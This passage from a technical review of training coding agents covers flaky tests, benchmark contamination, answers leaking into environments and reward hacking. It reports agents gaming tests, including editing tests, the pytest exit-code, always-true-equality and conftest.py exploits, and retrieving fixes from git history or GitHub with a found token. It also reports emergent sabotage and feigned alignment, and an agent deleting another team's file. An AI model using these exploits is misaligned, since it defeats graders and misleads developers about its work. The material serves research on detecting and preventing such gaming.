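Repeating the tests is the simplest remedy for random failures, and the extra computing time is easy to estimate. The DeepSWE training run produced about 102,000 rollouts on 4,500 tasks. Running the final tests three times per rollout instead of once would have added about 205,000 test runs. Screening every gold patch 59 times before training would have taken about 266,000. At the average of 21 seconds per run in Ding and colleagues' archive study, either option would take between 1,200 and 1,600 container-hours, but later training runs can reuse the screening results. Screening the 807,693 tasks in SWE-Universe the same way would take roughly 280,000 container-hours, so a developer might settle for a few runs per task and look more closely at tasks with any failure.

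The easiest way to handle a known flaky test is to quarantine it, which means leaving it out of the reward. Quarantining one of many pass-to-pass tests loses little coverage, but if the flaky test is the task's only fail-to-pass test, the developer has to fix it or drop the task. Outages need a different response because the tests may be sound. If infrastructure failures are labeled in the logs, the developer can leave the affected rollouts out of the update instead of scoring them 0.

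Pinning dependencies prevents outside changes from altering a verdict. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* froze a copy of the package index when it admitted each task, so that later rollouts would install identical software. It also recorded the web requests that tests made with the gold patch and replayed the responses during training. The main drawbacks are storage and maintenance. DeepSeek's platform used more than 130 terabytes of container images and other files in one week. Pinned software also goes out of date, and a recording made with the gold patch has no response for a correct patch that makes a different request.

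Supplying each patch with its own dependencies avoids that bias. After the agent submits, the grader identifies the libraries the patch needs, downloads them outside the container and then runs the tests offline. This adds work for every submission and makes grading depend on a download again. An agent could also cheat by requesting a later release of the project that already contains the fix. Ding and colleagues blocked the project's own modules to prevent this, but they have not yet shown that the method keeps rejecting wrong patches. A Python patch that the benchmark had rejected passed one of three runs with this method. It received no extra libraries, so an ordinary flaky test is the most likely explanation.

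## Answers that leak into training data or the task environment

An agent can pass sound, stable tests without debugging anything if it has access to the fix. The model may remember the fix from its training data (contamination), or the agent may find it while working (an environment leak). Better tests don't help in either case, because the patch is usually correct. A developer can close an environment leak by changing the container or network settings, but this doesn't affect what the model remembers.

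### Recalling a fix from training data

Most tasks come from popular open-source projects, and model developers also train on those projects' code, issues and release notes. OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about the parameter from Django's release notes and dated it to about version 4.1.

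Remembering a release note helps a model most when a test is too strict, because a single rollout in which the model recalls the required name can pass while the rest of its group fails. Training then strongly reinforces that recall.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the set. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over up to 15 turns, it could reword its questions, change the other model's general instructions or supply the first words of the reply, depending on what had worked. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information the reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second judge checked the strong cases to make sure it had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then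 reviewed the examples they published.

All three models reproduced material verbatim for some tasks. Gemini's published example is the most convincing. Given only a task's ID, the model output details of the issue and the patch, including the exact new pattern for valid usernames.

GPT-5.2 received a task's ID and all but the first word of the issue's title, and produced what OpenAI calls the exact gold patch. It reproduced the maintainers' two added lines from memory, but put them before the code that looks up a username supplied under another field name, such as email, while the maintainers put them after it. Where GPT-5.2 put them, the lines would reject a login that supplied the username that way.

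Claude quoted four lines of code from Astropy and the comment above them. The fix deleted these lines, so an agent that opened the unfixed file would see them anyway. Knowing which lines to delete amounts to knowing the fix, but the question had already said that the fix stopped a certain automatic conversion. A model that had memorised only the old file could have used that description to identify the code responsible.

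Before OpenAI's probe, *The SWE-bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) had argued that leading models were remembering instead of reasoning. Dan and colleagues cite it as evidence that models may have memorised popular repositories and their fixes.

OpenAI published examples but did not report the share of tasks affected. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this share for SWE-bench Verified. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, from general to specific, without giving it access to the code. They recorded any correct detail the model gave before they had revealed it. Every model they tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled part of the patch or the tests. The 18% figure is safer evidence of memorised answers, because the 65% figure includes tasks where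 the model only named the right file or function, which a knowledgeable programmer could sometimes guess from the issue.

Reciting a patch is good evidence that a model has seen it, but doesn't prove that the model needed to see it to solve the task. The username fix changes a few characters at the end of a pattern, and a strong model could probably work it out from the issue. A failed probe doesn't rule out contamination, since the questioner may not have found the right prompt, and a model may benefit from having seen a fix it can't recite. OpenAI's conclusion that progress on Verified increasingly reflects exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but its probe did not measure how much exposure raises scores.

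Chen, Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring this by disguising the tasks. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. The bug and the tests stayed the same. The share of tasks solved in one attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and renaming caused the largest drop of the four changes.

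Disguising the code could lower scores simply by making it harder to read, so the researchers repeated the experiment on tasks from March 2026, after all the models had been released. The agents again needed more steps, but their success rate held up. This suggests that much of the loss on Verified came from removing familiar material rather than from making the tasks harder. The comparison doesn't show whether the models had relied on knowing the fix or only on knowing the project. It may also understate the effect of memory, because the disguise doesn't change the logic of a remembered fix.

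### Controls on training data

Developers use contamination controls mainly to keep evaluations meaningful, because a model's score on benchmark tasks it has trained on is weak evidence of its skill on new ones.

The most direct control is to remove any training task that comes from a project in the benchmark. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues) did this for SWE-bench, which cut its collection by 44%, from 8,135 tasks to 4,578, and left tasks from only ten repositories. This control protects only SWE-bench, and only at this stage of training. The base model had already learned from large amounts of public code, which may have included the same projects.

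Another option is to evaluate a model only on tasks newer than the model. SWE-rebench continuously collects new issues for this purpose, and it supplied the March 2026 tasks in the disguise experiment. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that such collections are small and cover a limited range of issues. The tasks also go out of date, because the next model may train on them.

A canary string is a unique piece of random text that benchmark developers put in their files so that companies can find and remove the files from their training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these strings and password-protecting published datasets. Filtering works only if companies search for the string and every copy of the file retains it. Tasks mined from GitHub can also leak through the original issue and fix, which carry no canary and remain public.

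Developers can also choose projects whose restrictive licences might discourage companies from training on the code. But a licence makes training legally risky without technically preventing it, and outsiders usually can't check whether a company has left the code out.

Writing new tasks privately avoids most of these problems, though it takes the most work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark of tasks written by experts in codebases that models are unlikely to know well. Its developers compared every task with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets, looking for matching code versions, matching IDs and similar wording or code. A language model reviewed the closest pairs. None was a duplicate, although a few tasks changed the same component as a public one. The developers also watch the original projects, because a maintainer could independently publish a change that reveals a task's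 solution. OpenAI also favours private authoring but calls it resource-intensive, which is a serious obstacle for a training set with tens of thousands of tasks.

These controls reduce the problem. When OpenAI ran its probe on SWE-Bench Pro, it found contamination rarer and less severe than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

### Finding the answer during the task

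In November 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, collected several early cases of agents cheating in evaluations. Users of SWE-bench Verified had found agents reading about a project's future state in its repository. Scale AI had caught models searching the web for benchmark answers, and blocking Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had seen models access the grader's reference answers.

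The repository is the most obvious source of leaked answers. Git, which records a project's history, stores every saved version of the code. When a pipeline restores the files to their state before the fix, later versions, including the fix, stay in the container unless the pipeline deletes them. Removing the names that point to those versions is not enough, because Git can keep the underlying data for some time.

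The fix may also be elsewhere on the disk. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents with a mixture of tasks, describes an agent that was supposed to write missing code but instead found a finished copy in a folder left over from an earlier build and moved it into place. Another agent recovered the code from a second source folder, then repaired the resulting import errors. Installed copies of the project can leak the answer in the same way.

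If the network is open, the agent can visit the project's public pages or download a later release from a package server, and it may even find the benchmark's own solutions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an agent that accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It then found a GitHub access token in its environment, located the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded the solution. The agent carried out the recovery procedure itself, but it succeeded only because of the leaked information. A judge model flagged 24 of the 500 Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials that the model had passed as reward hacking, and four of those involved downloaded solutions.

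Task instructions can also leak answers. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro whose instructions revealed details of the solution or the tests. One set of instructions specified which block of code to update in which function. They rewrote 18 of the tasks to describe only the required behaviour and discarded the other four.

### Cleaning the history and limiting the network

The simplest way to clean a repository is to delete its whole history and save the old code as a new first version. This also removes information that a programmer would legitimately use, such as when and why a line changed. *SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include tracing bugs through a project's past, keeps the history up to a cut-off date chosen for each task, so agents can inspect and run any earlier version but no later one. Developers also clean the containers they use for training. The *Beam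 Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing later commits (saved versions in Git) and any leftover files that could reveal the reference solution.

Once the repository's history is clean, agents may look for answers online. Developers can block specific sites or allow only specific ones. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a revision of SWE-Bench Pro, blocks a list of websites that host code, though such a list can miss a site that carries another copy of the code. According to Dan and colleagues, the revision also hides test files from the agent and refines 102 tasks that public reports and outside audits had criticised.

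In their own revision, Dan and colleagues allow the agent's container to connect only to the server that runs the model. They also switch off search tools that run outside the container, because the container's network limits would not affect them. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a Go package as traffic to the model, and the network restriction blocked it.

Such strict network limits also prevent an agent from looking up documentation or installing a library, and an offline grader can reject a correct patch that needs a missing dependency. Dan and colleagues reopen the network for grading, after the agent has finished, because 32 tasks download something at that stage.

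### How much leaked answers raise scores

Before Dan and colleagues cut off network access, a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks, so it had apparently copied many answers that it could have worked out without help.

Zheng and colleagues saw a larger change. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while 15 failures became passes. Ordinary variation between runs should produce changes in both directions, so it probably explains only a small part of the 186. Some of the lost passes may have come from agents that used the network legitimately, but the imbalance is large enough to make scores from runs without the block hard to trust.

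*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents used a leaked answer and how much their scores depended on it. Three open models each attempted all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual three times, in containers with a cleaned history. Three language models then read every trajectory and voted on whether the agent had tried to retrieve or recall the real fix, and whether it had succeeded.

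| Model | Rollouts that passed with a leaked answer, network on | All rollouts that passed, network on | All rollouts that passed, network off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.7% | 80.6% | 71.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 63.9% | 87.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 72.1% | 89.6% | 76.9% |

With network access, about four fifths of Qwen's passing rollouts used a leaked answer, but removing that access lowered its score by only 12.7 points. As on SWE-Bench Pro, most leaks helped with tasks the model could solve anyway. The drop in score is therefore the better measure of how much leaks distort an evaluation. In training, the share of passes that used a leak matters more, because the update reinforces retrieving answers even when the model could have solved the task itself.

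With the network off, the judges still labeled 15% to 26% of rollouts as passing by using a leaked answer. The history had also been cleaned, so the models most likely remembered these answers from training, which network limits can't prevent. The same problem applies to the revised SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of its tasks without network access, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes are older than the models, so it may have recalled some of them.

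Ludwig and colleagues also told the agents to write their own solution, without using the original project, later versions or remembered code. With this instruction, the share of rollouts in which the agent tried to get the answer fell from 59–91% to 9–14%. When the network was off, the instruction barely affected scores or raised them slightly.

The instruction clearly changed what the agents did with their tools. Its effect on their use of remembered code is harder to assess, because the judges can detect recall only from what an agent writes, and an agent told not to use remembered code may still use it without mentioning it. People who checked a sample of Qwen's trajectories agreed with the judges 88% of the time about attempts and 82% about successes, but they could not see unwritten recall either.

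### Whether training teaches agents to look for answers

Some training environments have rewarded agents for retrieving answers. *Maco-RL* describes an early run in which agents used leaked reference code in 12.33% of the rollouts from an environment called CodeWorld. These rollouts made up 42.84% of the rewarded ones, so a rollout that used the leak was about five times as likely to earn the reward as one that did not. The run would have taught the model to look for copies of the reference code if the developers had not removed them.

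Public training sets leak answers too. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited the environments they used to train teams of agents. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE still contained the projects' full history, and 519 of the 2,698 tasks in MiMo also leaked. Removing the history was not enough, because agents then fetched the code from GitHub. On SWE-rebench-V2, 11 of 19 rollouts with full reward had fetched the answer over the network.

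In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether agents look for leaked answers even when there are none to find. Eight models each made three attempts at 20 new problems from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM, working in a sealed environment that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model still tried to recover them. Some searched the project's history for the fix. Others inspected Git's stored data directly, or searched the whole disk for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. These searches were concentrated on the hardest problems, and on two of the 20 problems no model searched for the answer.

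Gui concludes that the models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible because public training sets contain such leaks and because the behaviour is concentrated on hard problems, where training reinforces exploits most. Searching Git's stored data is also an unusual way to debug, which suggests that the models had practised looking for hidden versions.

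But the same pattern could have other causes. Programmers routinely check a project's history and later releases for a fix, and the models have read a lot of programmers' writing, so an agent may treat these sources as part of the job unless it is told to avoid them. The strong effect of a single instruction in Ludwig and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, though an instruction could also suppress a habit learned from training with leaked answers. Some of the commands that Gui counted also have innocent explanations.

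A general tendency to try everything when stuck would also lead agents to search more on hard problems, particularly since they spend longer on them. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Greater problem-solving ability could explain this pattern, but more capable models may also have had more reinforcement learning.

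Gui compared finished models whose training differed in many ways, so his results can't separate these explanations. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one in leaky environments and one in sealed ones, and then put both in a sealed environment. Helff and colleagues used this design in their experiment with two verifiers, but with logic puzzles.

Other studies differ widely on how common the behaviour is. Ludwig and colleagues also tested their three models on a benchmark of original tasks (called DeepSWE, like the earlier training project). Without the special instruction, the judges found attempts in 56% to 89% of rollouts, although at most 8% of rollouts passed with the help of a leaked answer. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found exploit attempts of any kind in only 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across 14 models. The two studies used different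 models, tasks and definitions. Ludwig and colleagues counted any attempt to look at the original project's later code, and even writing code from memory, so their figure includes behaviour milder than what most people would call cheating.

In evaluations, NIST counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's purpose as cheating, regardless of what the model intended or whether it broke a stated rule. This standard is also sensible for training, because the reward reinforces retrieving a leaked answer whatever the agent's reason for doing so.

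Sealing the environment stops agents from earning a reward by retrieving answers, but it may not remove their habit of searching for them. On the hardest tasks, where Gui saw most of the attempts, every rollout in a group may fail, in which case no update discourages the search. On easier tasks, an agent may search, find nothing, fix the bug honestly and receive the reward for the whole rollout, including the search. Beam's developers gave zero reward to passing submissions that a judge model classified as successful hacks, but that rule does not penalise a search that finds nothing. Discouraging the search itself requires a check on what the agent does during the rollout, such as the Qwen Team's monitor for answer retrieval.

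## How agents learn to game tests

In a sealed environment with no answer to copy, an agent can still earn the reward without doing the task. It can fit its code to the test cases it can see, change the tests, or interfere with the grading program.

### Three classes of exploit

The simplest exploit is to fit code to the visible cases, as with the hard-coded answer in the bill-splitting app. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which measures how readily models cheat on coding tests, describes a subtler version in which the code counts how many times a test has called it and changes its answer based on the count. The same approach works on any check that covers only part of the result. One task in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) was to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. An agent based on DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, saw that it never loaded the trained model,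 and handed in an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

An agent can change the tests by deleting a failing test, rewriting its expected result, or altering the problem statement that the test reads. This works only if the grader uses the agent's copy of those files.

Interfering with the grader is possible because a test has to run the agent's code. The test runner pytest loads that code into the same process that records the results. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three ways to take advantage of this:

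- The code ends the whole process with an exit code of zero before pytest can record a failure. A grader that reads only the exit code sees a pass.
- The function returns a special object whose equality check always answers "true". A test that compares it with 334 passes, and so would a test that compared it with anything else.
- The agent adds a file called `conftest.py`, which pytest loads automatically, and uses it to relabel failed tests as passed.

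### From a rare accident to a habit

Training reinforces an exploit once some rollout has found it by chance, provided that the exploit passes more often than honest work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment for observing this. In its number game, the model must combine the given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 23, for example, 3 × 5 + 8 is correct. The model receives one file containing the problem and another containing the test, and it can rewrite both. It can cheat by changing the target to 16 and answering 3 + 5 + 8, or by making the test always return "true". A separate check, which is never used in the reward, identifies honest passes by testing answers against the original problem.

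The researchers first trained eight open models directly with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the game.

They then added a common preliminary step, training the model to imitate worked examples from a stronger model. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied about 16,000 examples, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were hacks. Filtering by test result could not remove them because successful hacks pass the test.

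After imitating these examples, the models still almost never cheated. Most of them learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and in the final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems. As cheating spread, honest performance got worse, and some models stopped using correct methods they had used before. The examples also determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, rewrote the test in almost every hack, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target.

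Some models seemed resistant. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed below 20%. But in a follow-up experiment with only 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% when 5% of the examples were hacks. Those 100 hacks were fewer than in the first experiment, which suggests that for small models the share of hacks matters more than the number.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried to prevent the habit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Instructions not to edit the tests quickly suppressed cheating, but the share of problems the model really solved fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder wording. Reducing the reward for a detected hack worked better. If a hack receives a reward of 0.25 instead of 1, honest work has a higher expected reward once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, and honest performance recovered and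 kept improving. Deleting the hacked examples before the imitation step worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

Detecting hacks is unusually easy in this environment, because every hack involves an edit that a simple file comparison reveals. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing hacks can backfire when the monitor misses some, because the model can still practise those. They propose confining the updates from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters and deleting those parameters after training. This has worked in their experiments, which so far have used only small models and simple monitors.

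### When the habit does not form

Models don't always learn to hack, even when researchers want them to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty verifier, and one secure verifier shows which passes are honest. The easiest exploit requires only a particular phrase in a comment. The team tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the faulty verifier missed.

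The team then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%, so the training had taught Qwen how to hack without making it much more likely to do so unprompted.

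This seems to conflict with *Countdown-Code*, where Qwen3-8B learned to cheat often. But Qwen3-8B was first trained to imitate examples that included hacks, and one trick works on every *Countdown-Code* problem. With 26 exploits, a trick that works on one problem may fail on the next, so training is less likely to reinforce any single trick.

Prior knowledge of the testing environment also helps a model start gaming tests. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on synthetic documents about the testing environment, then trained them with reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. The instructions during reinforcement learning did not mention hacking, yet all four models learned to do it. In another version, where the instructions described the exploits, prohibiting them delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. A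 model trained on public code and documentation may already know much of what the synthetic documents contained, so a developer can't assume an agent doesn't know how pytest works.

### Effects beyond the original exploit

Khalifa and colleagues checked whether cheating learned in one faulty environment spreads to others by testing their trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and a language model judged whether each solution that passed them had cheated. Among those solutions, the share judged to be cheating rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the cheating solutions copied expected answers into the code, a different exploit from the one the models had learned in training.

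These percentages could rise without any increase in cheating if training made the models worse at honest programming. But for the share to rise from 4% to 41% that way, the number of honest passes would have to fall by about 94%. More cheating probably explains most of the change.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) found much broader effects. The researchers took a pretrained model, gave it information about the three pytest exploits through documents or instructions, and trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to hack, as they expected, and around the same point in training it also began to misbehave in ways that had never earned a reward. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' goals while reasoning about other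 ones. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting, worked better. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think cheating teaches a model to act like a rule-breaker only when the cheating is against instructions. Khalifa and colleagues also tried the technique and found that cheating nearly disappeared when they withdrew the permission after training, though honest performance dropped early on and only partly recovered.

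Anthropic supplied the knowledge of how to hack and chose vulnerable environments, so the study shows what learning to hack can lead to, but not how often ordinary training leads to the same results.

A related concern is that a model might learn to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward one coding style and developers who prefer another, and for the other copy they reversed the two preferences. The measure is

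grader gap = (how often copy 1 uses the style) − (how often copy 2 uses it),

where copy 1 believes that the grader rewards the style and copy 2 believes that the developers prefer it. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader when the two disagree.

The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, measured before safety training, while the model's preference for other authorities stayed close to zero. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed the tool to finish the task. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early on. To check the method, the researchers also measured a GPT-OSS model that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

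The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Helff and colleagues had also seen no shortcuts from an Olmo 3 model, so perhaps its training rewarded few exploits.

### Comparing finished models

Thaman tested 13 finished models on realistic tasks that offered shortcuts but did not require them. In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. An agent based on o3 listed the files in its folder, found one that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers from it in two steps.

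Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. In 180 tasks, these two rates would correspond to 25 exploits for R1-Zero and one for V3, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The cause is less clear, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, while V3's later training consisted mostly of imitating good answers. That imitation may have suppressed hacking in V3, in which case reinforcement learning would explain only part of the difference. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison covers all of each model's later training.

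Making the environment more secure cut the average exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. One change removed the grader's files from the agent's container, and the o3 agent then solved the log task honestly. Success rates did not fall, so the agents had mostly been taking shortcuts on tasks they could do without them. Harder versions of the tasks led to more exploits, even from models that had used almost none on the standard versions.

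### Tests that no honest solution can pass

When an agent passes the tests on an ordinary task, somebody has to work out whether it did so honestly or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this by changing the tests so that they contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, a language model changes a single expected value. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, the model keeps the original check and adds a second one that contradicts it. For tasks from SWE-bench, the developers confirmed that both the gold patch and an empty patch fail. The agent is told to follow the specification and report any faulty test, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

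GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating across several methods. These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiments on what changes the rates are still useful.

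The wording of the instructions had a large effect on cheating in the short problems. When the instructions only prohibited modifying the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time in the conflicting version. Telling them to stop and report a flawed test reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the SWE-bench tasks, the same kind of change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

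Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still use the other exploits.

### Hacking that spreads between agents

Developers increasingly run agents in teams that share code, and one agent's exploit can become an example for the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. The agents worked on *ImpossibleBench* problems and were instructed not to special-case the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. About 80% of the sessions used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

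When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had passed the tests. In the first round, when this record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

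In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that made one agent more likely to cheat would make its teammates more likely to cheat too. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the contents of the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

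Catching a cheat did not fully stop other agents from copying it. When a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked well when the cheat carried no label, with 20% of agents cheating, but 82% cheated despite the warning when the tests had already accepted the cheat.

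The habit also carried over to new problems within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

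None of these agents had their parameters updated, so what they learned lasted only as long as the conversation or the shared record. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues studied how hacks learned in training can spread this way. They used two models they had trained to hack as teammates, and gave other models the teammates' passing code from different tasks as reference material. Given ten examples containing the `conftest.py` exploit, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. An exploit that ended the process early spread much less, perhaps because `conftest.py` is a configuration file and looks like a normal part of a project. On hard tasks, the exploit sometimes persisted through a chain of agents after the original hacking agent had left. In one chain, the comments justifying it became more persuasive over time.

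Shared code could bring the problem back into training. If developers collect passing solutions from such a team and use them as examples for the next model, they may repeat the mistake in *Countdown-Code*, where hacked solutions caused the problem even though they made up only about 1% of the examples. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter a training set this way produce lasting misbehaviour.

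### Current rates and why they don't compare

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 recent models, the tracker publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates for Grok and the Claude models come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

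| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All these models faced the same scenarios, so a difference as large as that between 0.8% and 62.8% is meaningful. But an average doesn't show how a model's cheating is spread across scenarios. A model would average 8% if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, and the two cases would need different fixes.

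Comparing rates across test sets is much less safe, partly because the definitions differ. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was using. Vaid counts only passing the faulty test by a prohibited route. This difference may be one reason Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1% on one test set and zero on the other.

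Cheating rates also depend on whether an agent can succeed honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, an agent can only fail, report the test or cheat, whereas Thaman's tasks always have an honest solution. Khalifa and colleagues calculated their HumanEval rates among passing solutions only, while Gray Swan uses all runs. A finding that a model cheated at least once is even weaker evidence of how often it cheats. For example, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

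All these rates describe finished models, which further limits their use to a developer choosing a reward. Safety training may have suppressed hacking that was common in earlier checkpoints, so a low rate after release doesn't show that the tests gave sound rewards during training. Anthropic says that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour.

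## Hidden tests and protected graders

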